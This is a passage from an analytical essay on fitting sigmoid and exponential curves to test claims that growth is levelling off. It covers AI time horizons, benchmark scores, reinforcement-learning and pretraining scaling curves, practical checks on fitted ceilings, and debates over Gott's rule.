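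As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. The curve put the midpoint in late 2024 and the end of the wave in 2036. These dates were similar to those from their other series, which they present as confirmation. But both series stopped in 2023, while still growing fast, and early logistic fits often put the midpoint near the end of the data, so the agreement may reflect only a shared bias.

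More importantly, neither series measures what AI can do. Researchers could release fewer notable systems each year while each new one was much more capable than the last, or publish many more papers that added little. Even a correct forecast of these counts would not support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that AI is unlikely to surpass people comprehensively in the foreseeable future.

### Exponential forecasts under the same test

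METR's original exponential forecast was also too low. At one doubling every seven months, the 56-minute time horizon of February 2025 would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours, though on different tasks. That is more than three times the forecast after less than two years, but the exponential was still closer than the sigmoid's ceiling of 3.4 hours.

Forecasts of faster growth have a mixed record. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments that very fast progress might bring an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Growth was only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

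A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes four times out of five. AI 2027, a widely read scenario published in 2025, included a curve on which this horizon doubles faster each time. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the curve as predicting a horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only a little over an hour in February 2026.

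In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of the year, which combined the long-run exponential with some allowance for recent acceleration. Her median was 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered this much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The new tasks make the comparison rough, but it suggests that she reacted too strongly to one very high and very uncertain measurement.

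None of these results establishes the long-run shape of growth. Suppose the time horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 270 hours, ten times the level in November 2026. The horizon's percentage growth rate would now be only 10% below its starting value, which would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.0 (about 110 to 122 days). METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, far too wide to detect such a change. The slowdown would be even harder to detect with a ceiling of 2,700 hours, and if damping begins late, growth may not have slowed at all yet.

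Faster-than-exponential curves are also hard to forecast from. One argument for them is that a system able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an unlimited time horizon, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen, so a forecaster has to estimate the acceleration from small changes in an already noisy growth rate. Forecasts from a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, are even more sensitive to those changes.

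The scale used to measure capability also affects the apparent shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty for AI barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement in underlying ability could therefore make the time horizon grow quickly and then slow down, even without a ceiling.

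Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so none can be used to settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". This is a strong objection to claims about capability in general, but a forecast of the time horizon is still testable because people can time the tasks and count the successes. However, an inflection point on that scale needn't be one on another. For example, when a logistic curve is plotted on a logarithmic scale, its slope decreases throughout, so it has no inflection point.

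Progress also differs between kinds of work. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's series with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Five months of slower growth at one company can't establish a ceiling any more than METR's early data could, but it is a good reason not to apply METR's doubling time to work that is harder to check.

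## AI benchmarks and training runs, where the ceiling is known or can be tested

Nobody knows whether the time horizon has a ceiling, so a sigmoid fitted to it is hard to check until we see whether growth slows. Forecasts of benchmark scores and training runs are easier to check. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so forecasters know the ceiling in advance. A laboratory can use the early results of a training run to forecast its final result, then finish the run and compare.

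People use the word "saturation" for both of these, and also for a slowdown in AI as a whole:

- Benchmark saturation means that a test has run out of room. The best models answer almost every question correctly, so better models can't score much higher.
- A training method saturates when spending more computing power on it brings ever smaller gains.
- AI capability saturates when new models can do little more than old ones, however developers build them.

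A benchmark score can approach its maximum while the ability it measures is still growing. By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, was 94%, which left almost no room for improvement. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October.

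Progress with one training method doesn't show that AI is improving in general either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models trained on mathematics problems got better at mathematics and worse at some other tasks.

### Forecasting a score with a known ceiling

On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong) grow exponentially:

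y/(1 − y) = exp(r(t − t0))

Here y is the score as a fraction. With the ceiling fixed, a forecaster only has to estimate how fast the odds, y/(1 − y), are growing and when they will reach 1, at a score of 50%.

Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 10% to 20%, but going from 10% to 12% raises them by only 23%. Todd, who writes about AI, says the forecasts he made in 2025 were too low partly because he didn't fully appreciate this.

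In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% nine months later. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most other people's. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends.

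Low scores also contain little information about how fast the odds are growing. Suppose the best score on a 300-question test doubles from 1% to 2% in six months. That is a change from three correct answers to six, which could easily be luck. The table compares this with a later stage of the same growth. The ranges allow for one standard error in the growth rate, treating the questions as a random sample.

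| Two scores, six months apart | Growth in the odds over six months | Time from the second score to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, then 2% | 2.0-fold (1.0 to 4.1) | 4.3 years (2.2 years to never) |
| 33%, then 50% | 2.0-fold (1.7 to 2.4) | 1.6 years (1.3 to 2.0) |

A larger test would narrow these ranges, but the forecaster would still have to decide which past growth to extend. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best FrontierMath score going into 2025 was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3 model. By the end of the year it was 40.7%. If the odds had kept growing at their 2025 rate measured from 2%, the score would have been about 91% in September 2026 and reached 94% that November. At the rate measured from 24%, it would have been 55% in September 2026 and reached 94% only in early 2030. Both forecasts use the correct ceiling and the same latest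 score, but they reach 94% more than three years apart because only the first includes o3's jump in the growth it extends.

Some forecasts of test scores have been accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. Respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead, and those who counted o3 were starting from 24%, already well above zero. In the same survey, the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 62%, but the actual score was 82%.

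The ceiling is slightly uncertain because some questions are faulty. If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%. This hardly affects a forecast made when models score 2%, since lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% brings the midpoint forward by less than a tenth of a doubling time. It matters much more for judging the ability of models near the ceiling. A model that scores 94% has failed 6% of the questions if all the keys are correct, but only about 1% of the valid questions if 5% of the keys are wrong.

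### Putting many tests on one scale

A test is informative only while models score somewhere between almost nothing and almost everything. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to join tests of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that each score follows

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

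C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α controls how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Like METR's curve for success on tasks of different lengths, this sigmoid doesn't describe growth over time.

The table shows what the formula gives for two imaginary tests, both with α set to 4.

| Capability | Score on a test of difficulty 1 | Score on a test of difficulty 3 |
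| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% | 11.9% |
| 3.0 | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| 3.5 | 100.0% | 88.1% |

Capability rises by the same amount in every row. Scores on the easier test alone would show a plateau, while scores on the harder test alone would show sudden acceleration. Because some models have scores on both tests, the fit can place the tests on one scale and recover the steady growth.

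The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every α. The model is therefore not structurally identifiable until someone fixes two of its constants. Ho and colleagues did this by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1.

On the combined scale, the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Scores on many of the individual tests approached the maximum within a year or two, but the combined trend did not flatten. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived around then.

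The evidence that progress sped up on this scale is weaker. When Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, the slope almost doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated histories that had none. Epoch AI's later comparison of curves on unseen data is better evidence. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results.

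A joined scale still needs some tests that are hard enough. If the best models scored close to 100% on every test, their estimated capabilities would bunch together even if they were improving fast. On new tests, by contrast, nearly all scores are close to zero. Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates the difficulty of such tests, for the same reason that a sigmoid's midpoint is hard to estimate from early data. A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images.

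### Training runs that someone forecast and then finished

A training run is the closest thing to a controlled experiment for testing these forecasts. The model, data and method stay the same throughout, and researchers can forecast the later part of the run before carrying it out.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made such forecasts for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a language model attempts problems many times, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of the training. They fitted this curve:

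R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in hours on one graphics processor (GPU-hours). R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. The curve is logistic when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with B as the growth rate and the logarithm of C_mid as the midpoint.

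They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't yet follow the curve. They then fitted the curve to the next part of each run, forecast the rest and kept training. The table covers a model with 8 billion parameters, trained with two batch sizes, and a much larger model. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and the batch size is the amount of material it processes before each update. The shares of the gain are calculated from the fitted constants.

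| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Share of the eventual gain by the end of the fit | Run continued to (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, large batches | 50,000 | 10,909 | 93% | 100,000 | 0.645 |
| 8 billion parameters, standard batches | 8,000 | 2,542 | 90% | 16,000 | 0.610 |
| Larger model | 16,000 | 4,242 | 90% | 45,000 | 0.710 |

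The forecasts closely matched the finished runs. When Khatri and colleagues refitted the curve to all the data from the longest run, the estimated ceiling rose only from 0.645 to 0.655. They repeated the standard run three times, and the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they suggest an error margin of 0.02.

These sigmoid forecasts succeeded, but they all began well after the midpoint. In the longest run, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by the end of the fitted data, and doubling the compute took it to about 98%. The result agrees with the simulations and the epidemic record, in which fits became much more reliable once the data included the inflection point. It doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the ceiling from the first 5,000 GPU-hours.

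Even with data this far along, the ceiling depended on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, where D is another constant, to the same data, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The finished run showed that the sigmoid was better, but the margin of 0.02 doesn't include the uncertainty about which curve to use.

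Khatri and colleagues also searched only for ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. An upper limit like this can make uncertain estimates look stable, as it did in Sandberg and colleagues' Bayesian experiment. The limit probably made little difference to the longest run, whose estimated ceiling was far below it. It could matter more for a run that stopped early, because the search could not return a ceiling above 0.80, even if the evidence for a lower one was weak.

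### A harder test in 2026

Cheng and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and compared the sigmoid with a curve that has no ceiling:

R(C) = R0 + b·log(C/C_ref)

On this log-linear curve, every doubling of compute adds the same amount, set by b, to the score. C_ref is a reference level of compute. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported gains of this kind for its Muse Spark model in 2026.

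Researchers trained one copy of the model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, and each accounted for more than 99% of the variation on average.

After step 200, the model trained on mathematics alone followed the log-linear curve more closely. The model trained on the mixture leveled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. The quality of the fits at step 200 did not show which run would level off.

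Cheng and colleagues explain the similarity with a theory in which a model picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Training makes the model pick valid strategies more often, and gains must end once it almost always picks one. They prove that both curves approximate this process over a limited range, with an error that shrinks with the square of the range's width. If the chance of picking a valid strategy rises by 30 percentage points or less, the error bounds for both curves stay below 1%. A close fit over such a range is therefore no evidence for or against a nearby ceiling.

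Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the log-linear curve must eventually fail. Its success on one run means only that the slowdown was not yet visible.

Forecasts were also less reliable on unfamiliar material. Scores on mathematics tests followed the fitted curves well, while scores on coding and planning were more erratic. Cheng and colleagues point out that Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves only to scores on problems from the same collection as the training data. That is a sensible way to study a training method, but the resulting ceiling may not apply outside that collection.

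### The same problem upside down

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a piece of text) in a huge collection of writing. Researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss. Loss falls as models grow, so forecasters must estimate a floor instead of a ceiling.

The best-known formula comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who used it to plan a model called Chinchilla:

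L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink toward zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the floor. In principle, E is the part of the text that no model could predict, but in practice it is the constant that makes the formula fit best.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original estimate was wrong mainly because the fitting software had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's colleagues confirmed. The same fault made the stated uncertainty far too small. An interval as narrow as the one published for a number that governs how to divide compute between N and D would have required about 600,000 training runs, but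 the study probably had fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the chart's data again by a different method and found an interval more than 40 times as wide.

A difference of 0.13 in the floor considerably changes how much improvement seems to be left. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the original formula puts the loss 0.23 above its floor, while the corrected formula puts it 0.16 above its own.

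The three-point formula for a logistic ceiling can also estimate the floor of a training loss curve if compute rises by the same factor between points. The loss replaces 1/y and the floor replaces 1/K. Suppose the true floor is 1.8 and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining excess, giving losses of 2.6, 2.36 and 2.192. The estimated floor is 1.99 if the last loss is measured 1% too high, and 1.45 if it is measured 1% too low. The estimated room for improvement after the third point is then 0.23 or 0.72, compared with a true value of 0.39.

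Experiments with real models show the same sensitivity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained many small models of 4 to 34 million parameters and fitted the formula separately to different samples of 128 runs. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. The researchers conclude that estimates of the floor aren't reliable until the loss begins to level off.

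This uncertainty can change practical decisions. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs for a transformer, the standard type of language model, which differ in where they place a step that keeps the numbers inside the model at a manageable size. Placing it before each main operation worked better at every size they tested. When they let each design have its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that the other design would do better at some larger size, but when they assumed a shared floor, the curves predicted that it never would. They preferred the design that did better at sizes near those they had tested, partly because it was easier to tune.

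Estimates for today's largest models have a similar gap. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text, while the lowest loss reached by any model in its comparison was 0.638. The paper sensibly repeats its calculations with the floor at each value. The achieved loss only shows that the floor is no higher than 0.638, just as the highest level reached so far only shows that a ceiling is no lower than that level.

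Ignoring the floor doesn't avoid the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six models from one family with and without a floor, and the exponent that describes how fast loss falls changed by nearly a factor of two. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) instead assumes that two ways of building models that handle images share a floor, but it states that this is an assumption and that its data don't identify the floor.

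Abilities could also keep improving even when loss is close to its floor. Some abilities appear suddenly, so a small further fall in loss can come with a large rise in a test score. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

### When the recipe changes

The ceiling of a training run depends on the model, data and method used. Khatri and colleagues found several changes that raised it by more than their margin of error. Larger batches raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, letting the model write longer answers raised it by the same amount, and using a larger model raised it to 0.710.

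In an earlier version of the recipe, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when they made one part of the calculation more precise. Slight numerical differences between the program that generated answers and the program that updated the model had been holding the run back. A forecaster who fitted the original run could have estimated 0.52 correctly and still learned nothing about how hard the problems were or what the model could achieve. (The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, so such gains don't simply add up.)

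The floor on loss also depends on the training procedure and the information given to the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that more relevant context can reduce or remove and a part that it can't. Enlarging the model and its training data changes neither part. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) defines the floor for a particular training procedure, including the sources and mix of its data.

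Developers keep changing their recipes, so progress across the field follows the best curve available at each moment, much like the stacked S-curves of wind and solar power. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. With no increase in compute, that would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total trend of 0.55. The 0.3 figure is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5, because it depends on how much extra compute raises capability, which they could measure in only three families of models.

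A ceiling can still help developers choose between training recipes. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, small batches did better early in training, but larger ones overtook them and leveled off higher. A developer who compared only the early scores would have picked the worse batch size for a long run.

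## How to test a claim that growth is levelling off

Most claims that growth is levelling off come with a chart of a smooth curve approaching a ceiling. Anyone with the underlying numbers and a spreadsheet can test such a claim with six checks.

### Compare the ceiling with the latest data

The first test is to divide the latest level by the fitted ceiling. If the ratio is well below one half, the data stop before the inflection point and contain little information about the ceiling. A ratio close to one half is also a warning, because early fits tend to put the ceiling near twice the latest level, whatever the true ceiling is. The ratio was 47% for Pearl and Reed's fit to the American population, 41% to 54% for wind and solar power combined, and 57% for the forecast of 14 million COVID-19 cases. A ratio of 90%, as in the reinforcement learning runs, is much more reassuring.

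This check is weak because it divides by the fitted ceiling, which is the number in doubt. If the true ceiling is five times the fitted one, growth that appears to have reached 50% of its ceiling has really reached 10%. Sandberg and colleagues raise this objection to a rule of thumb from early COVID-19 research, that forecasts become reliable once cases pass a third of the ceiling. They might trust such a rule only if independent evidence established the ceiling.

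The next step is to remove the last few observations, refit the curve and check whether the estimated ceiling and midpoint shift with the endpoint of the data. The table shows the results for noise-free data from a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100 and an inflection point at time 3.5. Each row reports a logistic curve fitted to the three latest observations, taken one time unit apart.

| Time of latest observation | Latest level | Fitted ceiling | Fitted midpoint |
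| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14 | 22 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 28 | 44 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 44 | 65 | 3.3 |

The fitted ceiling stays at about one and a half times the latest level, and the midpoint stays just before the latest observation. At times 2 and 3, a forecaster would have wrongly announced that growth had just peaked.

Pearl and Reed's forecast does fairly well on this check, even though it was wrong. Applying their method to the censuses of 1790, 1840 and 1890 gives a ceiling of about 250 million and a midpoint in 1926, compared with 197 million and 1914 when the data run to 1910. The midpoint didn't move later when later data were used, but both ceilings are far below today's population. Passing this check is therefore only weak evidence for a forecast, although failing it is strong evidence against one.

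### Ask which other ceilings fit

A published chart usually shows only the best-fitting curve. To see how much the data constrain the ceiling, a reader needs the range of ceilings that fit nearly as well. Profile likelihood, which Simpson and Baker (2024), in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models*, explain through worked exercises, finds that range. For a logistic ceiling, the steps are:

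1. Decide what kind of random error the data contain. This gives a log-likelihood for any curve, which is higher when the curve makes the observed data more probable.
2. Find the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint with the highest log-likelihood.
3. Fix the ceiling at some other value, and refit only the growth rate and midpoint.
4. Record how far the log-likelihood has dropped from its highest value.
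5. Repeat for many ceilings, and for an exponential curve, which has no ceiling.
6. Keep every ceiling with a drop of less than 1.92. These form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

If the errors are normal with the same known standard deviation σ at every point, the drop in log-likelihood is the increase in the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², so ordinary least squares is enough.

The next table applies the method to levels of 1, 3.88 and 13.91, which come from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. Each level is assumed to have a typical error of 5%.

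| Fixed ceiling | Drop in log-likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 |
| No ceiling | 0.2 |

The data rule out only ceilings below about 30. With the same 5% errors, three levels that span the midpoint (3.88, 39.3 and 91.2) narrow the ceiling to between about 88 and 114.

*Parameter identifiability in PDE models of fluorescence recovery after photobleaching* (2023) distinguishes three shapes of likelihood profile. If the likelihood falls quickly on both sides of its peak, the data determine the parameter. If it stays high on one side, the parameter is not practically identifiable, and if it is completely flat, the parameter is not even structurally identifiable. Early growth data typically give a profile that is steep toward low ceilings and almost flat toward high ones.

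In a laboratory, researchers can sometimes sharpen a flat profile by temporarily changing the ceiling and measuring the population's response. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* finds in simulations that this works less well early in growth, when the ceiling hardly affects the population.

The interval will be too narrow if errors persist from one observation to the next. Qi and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise*, note that biased equipment or a wrong model can cause such errors, and represent them with a correlation that decays exponentially with the time between observations. A profile also assumes a single growth formula, so it is worth repeating with a Gompertz curve.

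### Plot percentage growth against the level

Oil forecasters estimated recoverable totals by plotting annual production as a fraction of cumulative production against cumulative production. The same kind of plot tests whether growth is logistic. If it is, the points follow a straight line that slopes downward. If the line is level, growth is still exponential. If the points slope downward and then flatten, the fitted ceiling is probably too low, as it often was for oil.

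If the points rise, no logistic curve describes the series as a whole. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that AI time horizons had been growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by METR's January 2026 update. A logistic ceiling fitted to such data must come from something other than slowing growth, such as the extra weight that least squares gives to the largest values. The post still expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing power. That forecast is based on inputs and doesn't depend on a fitted ceiling.

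Noise can make steady exponential growth look as if it is slowing when growth rate is plotted against the level at the start of each interval. An observation that is too high by chance moves its point to the right, and the growth measured from it comes out too low. Plotting each growth rate against the average of the levels at the start and end of the interval largely removes this bias.

### Make rival curves forecast hidden data

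A hindcast fits several curves to the first two-thirds of the series and compares their forecasts with the last third. The curves should include an exponential, a logistic and at least one other sigmoid. The test should be repeated from several cut-off dates, because a curve can forecast best once by luck. The forecasts should extend as far ahead as the claim does, since good six-month forecasts are little evidence about a ceiling five years away.

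The test is best run on both the original levels and their logarithms. Least squares on the original levels assumes that errors are about the same size throughout, while least squares on logarithms assumes that they grow in proportion to the level. Simpson and Baker use both assumptions, and point out that the first can give impossible results, such as a negative concentration. The scatter of the data around a smooth trend often shows which assumption is closer to the truth. If the two versions give very different ceilings, as they did for solar power, the ceiling depends more on the weighting than on the data.

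A series that has never slowed can't test a predicted ceiling, because an exponential curve may outperform a logistic one in every hindcast until the slowdown arrives. Completed growth histories of similar things are more useful, if the sample includes those that failed early.

### Look for support outside the series

Outside evidence is useful if it includes a numerical estimate of the limit and a reason why growth will slow before reaching it. The fact that growth must eventually end is not enough, because it gives neither a level nor a date. Modis, who defends logistic forecasting, asks forecasters to identify something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource.

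Sandberg and colleagues give an example from epidemics. If each case would infect R0 other people in a population with no immunity, new infections begin to fall once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has had the disease. That share is 50% if R0 is 2 and 75% if R0 is 4, so a twofold uncertainty about R0 leaves a fairly narrow range. The formula assumes that people mix at random and don't change their behavior. The final total is higher than this share because people continue to be infected after the number of new infections starts to fall.

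Some software makes the need for outside evidence explicit. Facebook's *Forecasting Growth*, part of the documentation for the forecasting program Prophet, tells users of the logistic option to supply the ceiling themselves, usually from data or knowledge of the market. This ceiling may change over time. The ceiling Wang and colleagues supplied for COVID-19 came from the same case counts as the rest of their forecast, so it had no independent support.

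### When would AI time horizons slow?

No outside evidence fixes a ceiling for AI time horizons, but for any proposed ceiling, a reader can calculate when growth would start to slow. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon at 27 hours. Suppose that growth is logistic and the ceiling is m times the present level. The present level divided by the room left above it is then 1/(m − 1). On a logistic curve this ratio doubles at a constant rate and reaches 1 at the midpoint, so the midpoint is

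log2(m − 1) doublings away.

For a ceiling ten times the present level, the wait is log2(9) = 3.17 doublings of 3.6 months each, or 11.4 months. The last column shows the wait for the inflection point of a Gompertz curve with the same ceiling and present doubling time.

| Ceiling as a multiple of the present level | Ceiling (hours) | Doublings to the logistic midpoint | Months, logistic | Months, Gompertz |
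| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 270 | 3.2 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 2,700 | 6.6 | 24 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 10.0 | 36 | 69 |

The form of the damping therefore matters a lot for high ceilings, as does the assumption that the underlying growth rate, r, stays constant. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, the logistic midpoints would be 22, 46 and 70 months away. Growth could also speed up, which would bring the midpoint forward for any given ceiling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report on Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

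Errors in the present level matter less. If the ceiling is a fixed number of hours, the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would move the midpoint by only about four months. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not check this.

The same calculation can convert a predicted midpoint date into a ceiling. Under the logistic assumptions, someone who expects the midpoint within six months is claiming that the ceiling is at most about 113 hours, or 4.2 times the present level. Others can then ask what would stop AI models from improving beyond that level.

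### A default for when nothing is known

When forecasters don't know what drives a trend, the blogger Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he applies it to rapid AI progress, which had lasted seven years counting from 2019. His default is therefore another seven years, and he puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

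The 22% follows from a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. If an observer arrives at a random moment in something's lifetime, the chance that it will continue for at least Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). For something seven years old to last two more years, Y is 2/7 and the chance is 7/9, so the chance of it ending sooner is 2/9, or 22%.

The estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. If it began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the same rule gives a 55% chance that it will end within two years.

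In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that the rule can't be a general method of prediction. He gives the example of an atom with a known decay rate. Its chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted, so its age doesn't help predict when it will decay.

In a second paper with the same main title, Caves (2008) explains the error using dogs. About half the dogs in a random sample are in the first half of their lives, but a 12-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching 24. Once the age is known, the chance of lasting twice as long depends on how long such things usually last. Gott's rule is correct only if the chance of lasting at least a time T is proportional to 1/T, which means there is no typical lifetime. For each of six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered in 1999 to bet Gott $1,000,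 at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Monton and Kierland reply in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott meant the rule only for cases with no other information about how long the process lasts. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees one that has been erupting for minutes and another for years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to continue for longer. Monton had criticized Gott's argument in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001), but by 2005 he considered it mostly right without other information. Caves also accepts the rule when nobody can identify a time scale, so the two sides differ mainly over how often such cases arise.

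AI forecasters know some of the relevant time scales, such as how long data centers take to build, and they know how much data centers cost. Alexander agrees that a model of the process is better than the default. For airspeed records, he says, an engineer could have worked out the limits of ramjets and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for what came next. The 22% is therefore a fallback for people who reject all such models. It is still a fair challenge to anyone who announces an imminent slowdown without a reason, since the same rule puts the chance of an end within six months at only 7%.

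Not knowing when growth will end and not knowing at what level it will end also lead to incompatible default estimates. If growth has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years, AI time horizons have an even chance of growing roughly 4,000-fold or more, even at the older doubling time of seven months. The corresponding rule for levels gives an even chance that the ceiling is less than twice the present level. Someone who knows nothing about either has no reason to prefer one estimate over the other. Sandberg and colleagues add that a sigmoid spends most of its time near zero or near its ceiling, so it is unlikely to be found halfway up.

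### Is an early ceiling a lower bound?

Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early fitted ceiling as a lower bound. This would have helped users of the forecasts for the American population, solar power and COVID-19, which were all too low. But it is only a rule of thumb, and it would have failed badly for the logistic fit to early world oil production.

The rule is expected to fail when most of the damping arrives early. With very precise data, it fails when damping arrives late. For example, suppose the damping factor is 1 − (y/K)² and the true ceiling is 100. Levels of 1, 3.997 and 15.80, measured at equal time intervals, lie on this curve, but a logistic curve through them has a ceiling of about 800.

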